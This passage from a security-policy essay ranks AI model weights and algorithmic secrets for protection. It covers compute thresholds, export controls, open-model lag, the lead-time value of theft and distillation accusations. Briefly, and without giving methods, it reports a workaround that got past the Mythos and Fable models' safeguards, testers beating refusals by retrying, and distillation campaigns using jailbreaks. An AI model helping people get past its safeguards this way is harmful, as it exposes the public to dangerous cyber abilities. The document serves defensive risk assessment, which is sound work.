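The developer chooses the parameter count when it designs the network. It can then estimate the training compute with a common rule of thumb, about six operations per parameter per token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. The developer has to make this estimate well before training, because it must reserve the chips. An auditor can check the figure against records of chip use, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a model would "significantly help" an amateur build a weapon.

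Several governments have set thresholds based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

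Parameter counts have become hard to interpret because many models are now sparse, using only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training the model took 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The rule of thumb (6 × parameters × training tokens) gives that figure for 22 billion parameters and about 36 trillion tokens. Using all 235 billion parameters would give an estimate more than ten times too high.

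A model with more parameters has a larger weights file, which takes longer to smuggle out. File size therefore matters for choosing controls but not for assigning the tier, because a smaller file with the same capabilities would be just as harmful if stolen.

### Six models in a different order

Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data from May 2026, compute and capability are only loosely related across companies and years.

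| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

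GPT-4 ranks third of the six models by training compute and last by score. A threshold of 10^26 would include only Grok 4. A threshold of 10^25 would also include GPT-5 and GPT-4, but it would exclude Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher than GPT-4.

The margins of error on the four highest scores overlap, so these figures don't establish that GPT-5 is better than Grok 4. They suggest that Moonshot's model has about the same general ability as xAI's with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute, if the speculative compute figure for Grok 4 is roughly right. The ECI measures general ability, so it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

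### What the compute figure leaves out

Much of the difference comes from better methods, some of which apply after pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive.

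In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold cut in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, varies with the benchmark, and covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 as a whole, because it ran more experiments.

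A large training run can also produce a disappointing model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Distillation makes training compute even harder to define, because a small model gains abilities that came from training a large one. Epoch AI's researchers ask whether the large model's compute should count towards the small model's total. Excluding it means a very capable model can stay below any compute threshold, while including it requires the developer to record which models produced which training data.

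Small models can be strong. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, the smaller version of GPT-5, scores 146. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest flagship model at the time, came out the same week and scores 145.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into by itself. One range requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for more than 100 attempts. A developer that tests its model with a much smaller budget may underestimate what a thief could do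 with it.

A specialised model can fall below every legal compute threshold and still be dangerous. Suppose a company's biology team trains a model with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens of genetic sequence. By the rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 17,000 times below a threshold of 10^26. It is also below the 10^23 threshold that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A low tier would be fine if the model only predicts how milk proteins fold, but if it can suggest how a virus might evade immunity, it could need a higher tier than the company's chatbot.

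### A fixed line wears away

Suppose the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^25 after eight months, 2.5 × 10^25 after 16 months and 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. A rule with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would by then exclude a model as capable as those it was written to cover.

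The eight-month halving time is an assumption, but one pair of models in Epoch AI's data fits it well. DeepSeek-V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4 and used about 6.4 times less compute, very close to the reduction expected from halving every eight months. It also scored seven points higher, so the true rate for this pair was probably faster. One pair is weak evidence, and progress may come in jumps. For example, the tenfold saving from reasoning techniques equals more than two years of halving at the assumed rate.

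Lowering the training compute threshold on a schedule can bring outdated models under protection. A threshold of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4, which is now far behind models that anyone can download.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It has to fall as methods improve if the rule is meant to catch models with a fixed dangerous ability, but rise as developers use more compute if the rule is meant to catch whatever is at the frontier. A rule-maker who hasn't chosen between these purposes can't tell whether an old threshold is now too high or too low.

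### Two American export controls

The United States has tried to control model exports both by compute and by name. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, made the first attempt with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if training took more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the count included later training such as fine-tuning. A developer therefore could not have stayed under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

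BIS said it controlled weights in particular because model architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train. Thieves can also copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

BIS also warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. Its compute threshold would have missed most of these specialised models. This may have been a deliberate trade-off, since BIS wanted to leave the vast majority of AI technology outside its controls.

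The second attempt began on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround gave access to the models' unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

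| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brought a model under control | Closed weights and more than 10^26 training operations | Its name |
| What needed a licence | Exporting or transferring the weights | Exporting or transferring the model, including remote use |
| Recipients covered | Anyone in any country, with exceptions for low-risk places and approved users | Every foreign person, including Anthropic's own staff in the United States |
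| Use through an app or programming interface | No new limits | Licence needed |
| Openly released weights | Exempt | Outside the letter, which named only Anthropic's models |
| What became of it | The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it | Partly relaxed on 26 June, withdrawn on 30 June |

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The exemptions of 26 June let certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

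The letter's legal basis was disputed. According to Mayer Brown, treating a model itself as a controlled technology, rather than its weights or source code, is novel. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic also planned new classifiers to block harmful cyber requests, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

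Those classifiers would not protect a stolen copy, so a developer should not lower the tier of a model's weights just because a government has lifted restrictions on its customers. The Diffusion Rule is the closer of the two controls to a protection tier, because it governed who could hold the weights.

Identifying models by name avoids the errors of a compute threshold, but someone has to discover the danger first. Customers were already using Mythos and Fable when the letter arrived. Anthropic also had difficulty separating users, which suggests that each model's inventory entry could list the staff and services that depend on it. The company would then know in advance what a sudden restriction would interrupt.

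### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for ranking weights by training compute is that a developer knows how much a run will use before it starts. Tests of dangerous abilities come weeks or months later, when copies of the weights may already be on poorly protected servers.

Compute is also a better guide to capability within one company than across the industry. A developer's own models share many methods and much of their data, so a much larger run will usually produce a better model. Epoch AI expected the link between compute and capability to tighten again. By one estimate it cites, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and developers would then have to increase total training compute to improve their models much further. Epoch AI therefore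 predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5.

A developer can use training compute to set a provisional tier. For instance, it could find the top-tier model that took the least compute to train, and place any new model that takes more than a tenth of that amount in the same tier until tests are complete. A tenth allows for about two years of steady halving in the compute needed to reach a given capability, or for one improvement as large as the one from reasoning techniques. If the new model turns out to be harmless, the developer will have been inconvenienced for a few weeks.

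The filter should only be able to raise a model's tier. A run below the line also needs the provisional top tier if any of these apply:

- The training data include specialised material on dangerous biology or chemistry.
- The model learns from the answers of a top-tier model, or starts from its weights.
- The post-training aims at a skill with obvious potential for harm, such as breaking into computers.

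Teams may be tempted to keep a training run just under the compute threshold to avoid inconvenient controls. Counting the compute used in every later stage of training, as the Diffusion Rule did, removes one way of doing this.

### Place each kind of weights by what it can do

Once a model has been tested, its tier should depend on its capability instead of its training compute. Developers should test the most dangerous version that a competent thief could make from the stolen weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an openly released model, occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. A refusal in testing is therefore not evidence that theft of the weights would do little harm.

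Rankings should also be separate for each danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index that mostly measures how well a model can write working exploits. A low score on that index would not show whether the model is dangerous in biology. A high score can also overstate the danger, because test environments are often easier than real targets. AISI's ranges, for example, have no active defenders.

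| Weights | Starting tier | Evidence for a lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Newest finished model | Set by its harm and lasting uplift, with safeguards removed | An openly released equivalent for every relevant danger |
| Variant without safety training | Same as the finished model | The same evidence as for the finished model |
| Base model | Same as the finished model | Tests after competent post-training by people who don't use the company's secret methods |
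| Checkpoint | Same as the planned final model | Tests of that checkpoint, or its position early in the run |
| Small model distilled from a larger one | Same as the larger model | Its own tests |
| Small specialised model | Set by a specialist in the relevant danger | Tests of what it adds to public tools |
| Older model | The tier it already has | An openly released equivalent |

A variant without safety training saves a thief only a little work, so reducing the number of authorised users matters more than giving it a separate tier. Testers may need to use it, but sales staff and customer services don't.

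In Epoch AI's older cost example, stealing the base model would save a thief $200 million of a $202 million training bill. In the newer example, it would save $20 million of $22 million. A state could easily afford the remaining $2 million in either case, but money may not be enough, because the thief also needs good training data and the know-how to use it. If the developer's post-training methods are much better than the public ones, the base model could belong one tier lower, so the test should use only methods that a thief could plausibly have.

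Checkpoints from earlier in a training run quickly become less valuable. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a checkpoint from halfway through a run is about as good as a finished model trained with the full run's compute eight months earlier. A checkpoint from one tenth of the way through is about 27 months behind. These figures are approximate, partly because developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of a run, which boosts performance. A thief could do the same with a stolen checkpoint at modest cost.

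A developer could therefore keep all checkpoints from the second half of a frontier run in the final model's tier. It would need to test earlier checkpoints only if it wanted to store them more cheaply, and deleting them is often simpler.

Small general models need testing even when they look like reduced versions of larger models. A distilled model may lose most of its teacher's knowledge of chemistry but keep its skill at writing exploits, or the reverse. Its average score on general benchmarks would not show which.

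### When a model may move down

A model's harm score can fall once a thief could download an equally dangerous model instead. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI measured the best open model's lag from the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag grew to six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

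Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four.

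AISI found that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months in cyber abilities. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but on the cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to have shrunk. Epoch AI's later *Open-weight models* (October 2026) estimates the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

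Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If so, the strongest protection for a model's weights may matter most in the first few months after the model is finished, including the time before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open equivalent arrives four months after release. The model would have been worth stealing for seven months.

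Developers should never lower a model's tier solely because time has passed. The average time open models take to catch up with closed ones is based on past models, and the next closed model may be a bigger advance. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

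The developer should instead name a specific open model and test both models under the same conditions, with refusals removed and equal token budgets. It should do this for each danger that put its own model in the tier. AISI says its cyber results can't support conclusions about other capabilities. An open model that matches an old flagship at hacking might still be much worse at biology, in which case the flagship should stay in its tier.

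When an open model really does match a closed one, keeping the closed model's weights in their old tier achieves little. Epoch AI's researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A thief who wanted that ability would have no reason to steal a closed model that was no better at it.

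An equivalent open model removes only the risk that a thief gains new abilities. The stolen weights may still reveal current training methods or memorised private data, and if customers still use the old model, a thief could practise on the copy before attacking the live service. A developer should check for each of these risks before moving the weights to cheaper storage. A model that a customer has fine-tuned on confidential records may have to stay in a high tier long after its general abilities have become ordinary.

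## Estimate what theft is worth in lead time and replacement compute

A rival has some reason to steal a closed model until an open equivalent exists, and a developer can estimate how strong that reason is from lead time and replacement compute. Lead time is the number of months a rival saves by stealing an asset instead of producing an equivalent. Replacement compute is the computation the rival would need to produce that equivalent itself. Both help refine the 1-to-5 uplift score. Neither measures harm, because a terrorist group that gets a dangerous model four months early may need only a week to use it.

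### For weights, compare retraining with waiting

A rival that wants the equivalent of a closed model can train one or wait for someone to release one openly. The lead time gained by stealing the weights is the shorter of these two times.

Suppose a developer trained its model with 10^26 operations. A rival's methods are half as efficient, so the replacement compute is 2 × 10^26 operations. The rival owns 20,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (less than the advertised speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data). Together the chips do 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so training a replacement would take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. But if an open equivalent is due in four months, which was the average lag in early 2026, the theft saves the rival only four months.

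The answer depends heavily on who the rival is. All the rivals below are invented, and all need 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Rival's chips | Time to retrain | Open equivalent due in | Lead time from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 8 years | 4 months | 4 months |
| 20,000 | 9.5 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 1.9 months | 4 months | 1.9 months |
| 20,000 | 9.5 months | No date in sight | 9.5 months |

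The best-equipped rival gains the least lead time from theft, because it could train its own model in two months. A rival gains the most when it is short of chips and the stolen model is far ahead of any open model.

Repeating the 20,000-chip run would take about 139 million chip-hours and cost $278 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A rival willing to wait for the open equivalent avoids that cost, so the developer should value the theft as four months of early use.

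The retraining time is a minimum because it covers only the final run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in compute for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served many projects, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a rival that budgeted only for the final run would clearly budget too little. A developer can use its own records to estimate how long the rival would need for data, trial runs and failures, and add those months to the retraining time.

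Stealing takes time as well. If the thief needs two months to get the file out, a four-month lead shrinks to two.

### For insights, convert a multiplier into months

The estimate for an algorithmic insight starts from its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for a given level of performance, because an insight has no training run of its own to measure. With a multiplier of 3, a training run that used to take 3 × 10^26 operations takes 10^26.

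Rivals also get more efficient without stealing anything. Suppose a rival's efficiency grows by a factor of g every year. After t months it has grown by g^(t/12). The theft of an insight with multiplier m saves the time the rival would have needed to gain the same factor by ordinary progress. Setting g^(t/12) equal to m and solving for t gives

t = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If m equals g, the insight is worth exactly a year.

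| Yearly gain (g) | Lead time for m = 1.2 | Lead time for m = 3 | Lead time for m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.2 months | 7.4 months | 15 months |
| 16 | 0.8 months | 4.8 months | 10 months |
| 60 | 0.5 months | 3.2 months | 6.7 months |

Stealing an insight saves a rival fewer months when the field moves faster, because the rival would have caught up sooner anyway. The saving also can't exceed the time until the insight becomes public, so stealing a method that somebody will publish in two months saves at most two months, even if the formula gives a higher figure.

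The replacement compute of an insight is the compute used by the experiments needed to rediscover it, which can be far less than the compute the insight saves. For example, a rival might find a method with a multiplier of 3 after 50 trials of 10^23 operations each, or 5 × 10^24 in total. Using the method once, in a run of 10^26 operations, would save 2 × 10^26 operations, 40 times as many as the trials used. The number of trials depends mostly on whether the rival knows where to look, which outsiders can't estimate well.

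### Where the yearly rates come from

The four rates in the table differ by a factor of 20, and all of them come from serious attempts to measure progress.

The lowest estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all measured by how well the model predicts ordinary text. It fitted an equation in which the models' size and data become more effective every year, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, so a multiplier of 3 could be worth from 8 to 22 months on this evidence alone. The study covers only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares its estimate with a 2025 guess of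 about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one capability scale, and assumed that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms. They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute, and the average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

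That result depends on just 12 of Meta's Llama models, from three families. Using only Llama 2 gives a rate of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. At a rate of 1, the formula for lead time has no finite answer, since a rival that makes no progress never catches up.

The two highest rates are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post published the same month by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. It takes a simpler approach to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a public capability index, the analysis finds the least training compute that had reached that score by each date and fits a line through the points. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold, with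 an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Some of the individual lines are hard to believe. One falls about twofold a year and another nearly 30,000-fold. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the steep results. The critic withdrew that objection because leaving both out lowered the average only from 60 to 44 and did not change the median. Other objections remain, such as the likelihood that companies tune newer models to the benchmarks. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, which is much closer to MIRI's estimate than to a threefold gain.

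### Why the rates disagree

The largest difference is in what the researchers set out to measure. MIRI measured catch-up, or how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. A company catching up knows the goal is achievable and can train on the answers of better models, which is called distillation. Ho and Denain's team wanted to know how much algorithmic improvements advance the leading models, so they excluded distilled models where they could identify them.

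MIRI's figures also include gains from post-training, which the 2024 study excludes, but mostly count only pre-training compute. They also use reasoning models at their highest effort. A model that uses more compute on each question can reach a given score with less training, so some of the apparent reduction in compute is a shift from training to use.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, finds that published error bars for the growth rate run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author, who worked on some of those estimates, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A multiplier of 3 is then worth 5.7 months at the best guess, and between 3.4 and 19 months across the interval. The author also accepts that one of his papers wrongly treated every company as equally good at any given date, which could have made the growth rate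 look up to nine times too fast.

Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, which at 10-fold a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency. The essay attributes a large part of that gain to better data. This matters more for a tier scheme than the exact rate, because it suggests that a secret way of choosing or generating training data may have a bigger multiplier than a clever change to the network.

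Falling prices are a poor substitute for these rates. MIRI's post finds that the price per token for a given score fell about 82-fold a year, but prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware, and newer models often use more tokens per answer.

### Choose the rate for a particular rival

The right value of g is the rate at which the rival would improve without the theft. A rival that is level with the developer has to invent its next methods itself, so a rate between 3 and 10 seems reasonable. A follower can copy published ideas and learn from stronger models, so a rate between 6 and 60 may be more suitable. The multiplier m and the rate g should also come from the same kind of test. If engineers measured m by how well a model predicts text, the 2024 rate is the natural choice for g.

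All of these rates include the effect of any ideas that have already leaked between companies, so a measured g partly reflects past theft and loose talk. If a developer really closed its leaks, a rival might improve more slowly, which would make each stolen insight worth more.

The formula also holds the rival's chips constant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite roughly fivefold annual growth in frontier models' training compute. If a rival's compute grows that fast while its methods improve threefold, its effective compute (the two gains multiplied together) grows 15-fold. A multiplier of 3 then saves 4.9 months instead of 12. At the other three rates, it saves 3.9, 3.0 and 2.3 months.

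This leaves a range from 2.3 to 12 months for one insight, which is often narrow enough to settle the uplift score. An asset gets the top score of 5 if it closes most of a rival's gap with the leader. If the rival is four months behind, every figure in the range closes more than half of the gap, so the insight scores 5 whichever rate is right. If the rival is three years behind, even 12 months would close only a third of the gap, so the insight scores 4 for speeding up the rival's main programme. The choice of rate changes the score only for rivals in between, and the inventory entry should then record both values.

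### What the formulas leave out

A stolen insight is valuable to a thief only if the thief can use it. The rival with 2,000 chips would need about eight years for its training run, and an insight with a multiplier of 3 would cut that to 2.6 years. Even if the formula gives seven months of lead time, this rival still can't build a frontier model before it becomes obsolete. It may also lack the data or the engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a thief in this position might use an insight to close one gap instead of copying a whole system.

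Such a thief could sell the insight, so the developer should estimate lead time for the best-equipped likely buyer, as it should for uplift. That estimate can still understate the loss, because the thief can sell the insight to several companies, and the developer then loses its lead over all of them.

The multiplier can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. According to Epoch AI's essay, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, though the experiments stopped at least five orders of magnitude short of that. If other insights behave similarly, a multiplier measured in a small trial will understate the gain to a thief with a large cluster. A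 developer should measure m at several sizes and check whether it rises with size.

Most of the measured gain in that study came from two changes, the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Because this kind of progress comes in jumps, a rival that misses one of the rare large ones may wait much longer than a smooth yearly rate implies. The formula is therefore least reliable for the most important insights.

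A stolen insight also saves compute in every run that uses it. Suppose a rival uses a stolen method with a multiplier of 3 in successive runs of 1, 3 and 9 × 10^26 operations. Without it, each run would have needed three times as much compute, so the theft saves 2.6 × 10^27 operations in total. The months gained do not add up across runs, because the rival stays about the same number of months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, until the point when it would have found the method itself.

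Stolen insights may overlap with each other and with what the thief already knows. Two methods for removing low-quality text might each have a multiplier of 3 but a combined multiplier of only 5, because they remove many of the same pages. At a yearly gain of 6, the pair is worth 10.8 months of lead time, while adding their separate lead times would give 14.7. The developer should test its most valuable methods together where it can, and treat a sum of separate estimates as an upper limit.

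### Published attempts to price a theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay Situational Awareness values American companies' algorithmic secrets as highly as anyone has. He argued that protecting them until human-level AI arrives could easily be worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute, based on efficiency gains of about threefold a year. He pointed out that American export controls on chips raise Chinese companies' compute costs by perhaps threefold, so a leak that let those companies do three times as much with the same compute would cancel the controls' effect.

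By the formula, a factor of 10 to 100 is worth two to four years at his rate, but only 10 to 20 months at 16-fold a year. Both estimates cover several years of accumulated secrets, so a developer would be wrong to apply either to a single training recipe.

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) gives much more specific numbers for theft. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and an invented Chinese company, DeepCent, steals a model from its American rival, OpenBrain. Dean added quantities to RAND's security levels. To meet a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing a frontier model in under two months. For algorithmic secrets, it must have the same chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte (about 170 words of English) of the most useful ten kilobytes of information from the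 past month.

Ranking a month's discoveries and asking how much of the top ten kilobytes could leak is an exercise worth copying. The one-kilobyte limit is less convincing because a single sentence may hold most of the value. Dean also wrote that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his example of one kilobyte against two terabytes gives a factor of two billion.

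Dean also forecast that in December 2026, 2,000 OpenBrain employees would have privileged access to recent secrets and 20 of them would be leaking to China. His starting rate of 0.5% leaking in 2024 roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. He also drew on polls at security workshops, in which 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would probably steal an American frontier model before 2030. These are guesses by small groups about the chance of theft, which should not affect an asset's tier.

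Dean's tables show the value of the theft only indirectly, through the speed of DeepCent's research. AI makes that research 1.5 times as fast in December 2026 and four times as fast in April 2027, after the theft. If the stolen model caused the whole increase and the advantage lasted four months, DeepCent would do as much research in that time as it could in 16 months without AI, instead of six. A lead time based on retraining would leave out the further progress that the stolen model makes possible. But OpenBrain stole nothing, and its research speedup still rises from 2 to 5 times over the same months, so the tables don't isolate what the theft contributed.

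Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Dean's forecast as an example of the quantitative approach, but they "do not attempt to assess or quantify the impact" of stealing particular insights and concentrate instead on vulnerabilities and countermeasures. In their view, judging how sensitive an insight is also requires considering factors outside their study, such as the chance of independent discovery and the state of competition.

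This caution is reasonable because the published rates vary so widely. But a developer has to put each insight in some tier, and if it doesn't make an explicit estimate, it will rely on an unstated one. The arithmetic is useful mainly for separating an insight worth a few days from one worth a year, and it can't reliably rank an insight worth five months against one worth seven.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

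A rival can distil a closed model by collecting its answers through the public interface. This lowers the cost of building a replacement, so stealing the weights is worth less.

Suppose distillation let the rival with 20,000 chips reach the same ability with a quarter of the compute. Retraining would then take 72 days instead of 289. Stealing the weights would save the rival 72 days, because it could finish retraining before the open equivalent is due in four months.

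Distillation can save a lot of compute in favourable cases. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. But DistilBERT's makers had full access to the teacher, whereas a customer of a closed model sees little more than its answers. A rival also can't distil a model that the developer hasn't released, so theft of the weights is worth most before release. Even after release, a rival can't easily copy an ability that the safeguards block, so distillation is no reason to lower a model's harm score.

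### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The average of about 670 exchanges per account might not look unusual for a busy customer.

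Anthropic also called distillation a legitimate method that companies routinely apply to their own models. It objected to the false accounts and the use of a competitor's model. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month in a letter to members of the House committee on China. The company said it had seen evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American companies, including by new and disguised methods (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

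The White House made its accusation in a memo of 23 April, in which science adviser Michael Kratsios blamed entities "principally based in China" without naming any company. He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks to get past safeguards, according to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026). He conceded that the resulting models do not fully match the originals. But he was concerned that they appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, as ASIS International reports, and that their makers can strip out the safety measures. The bill that a House committee had backed the day before would require official assessments of such campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would provide powers to impose sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

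The best-known replies come from the Chinese government, not the three companies. One is the commerce ministry's point about how quickly Chinese models appear. The foreign ministry also called the charge "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*, which relays an Ars Technica report. Outsiders would need the account records to judge whether the campaigns took place as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them.

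Even if they did, the accusations don't establish how much time or compute the campaigns saved. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the roughly 36 trillion implied for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could plausibly replace a lot of expensive post-training data, especially for a narrow skill such as coding, and spare the rival many experiments. The benefit would then be large for the skills the questions covered and small for everything else, which fits Kratsios's remark about selected benchmarks.

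A developer should estimate twice how much lead time a thief would gain from a released model's weights, first assuming that rivals can distil the model and then assuming that the developer blocks them. The second estimate will be higher. A developer that gets better at detecting distillation and closing fraudulent accounts therefore makes its weights more worth stealing, and may need to check that they are still protected well enough. Stored transcripts from internal models also become more attractive, because a thief who copies them has no account limits to evade.

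## Place algorithmic insights and source code

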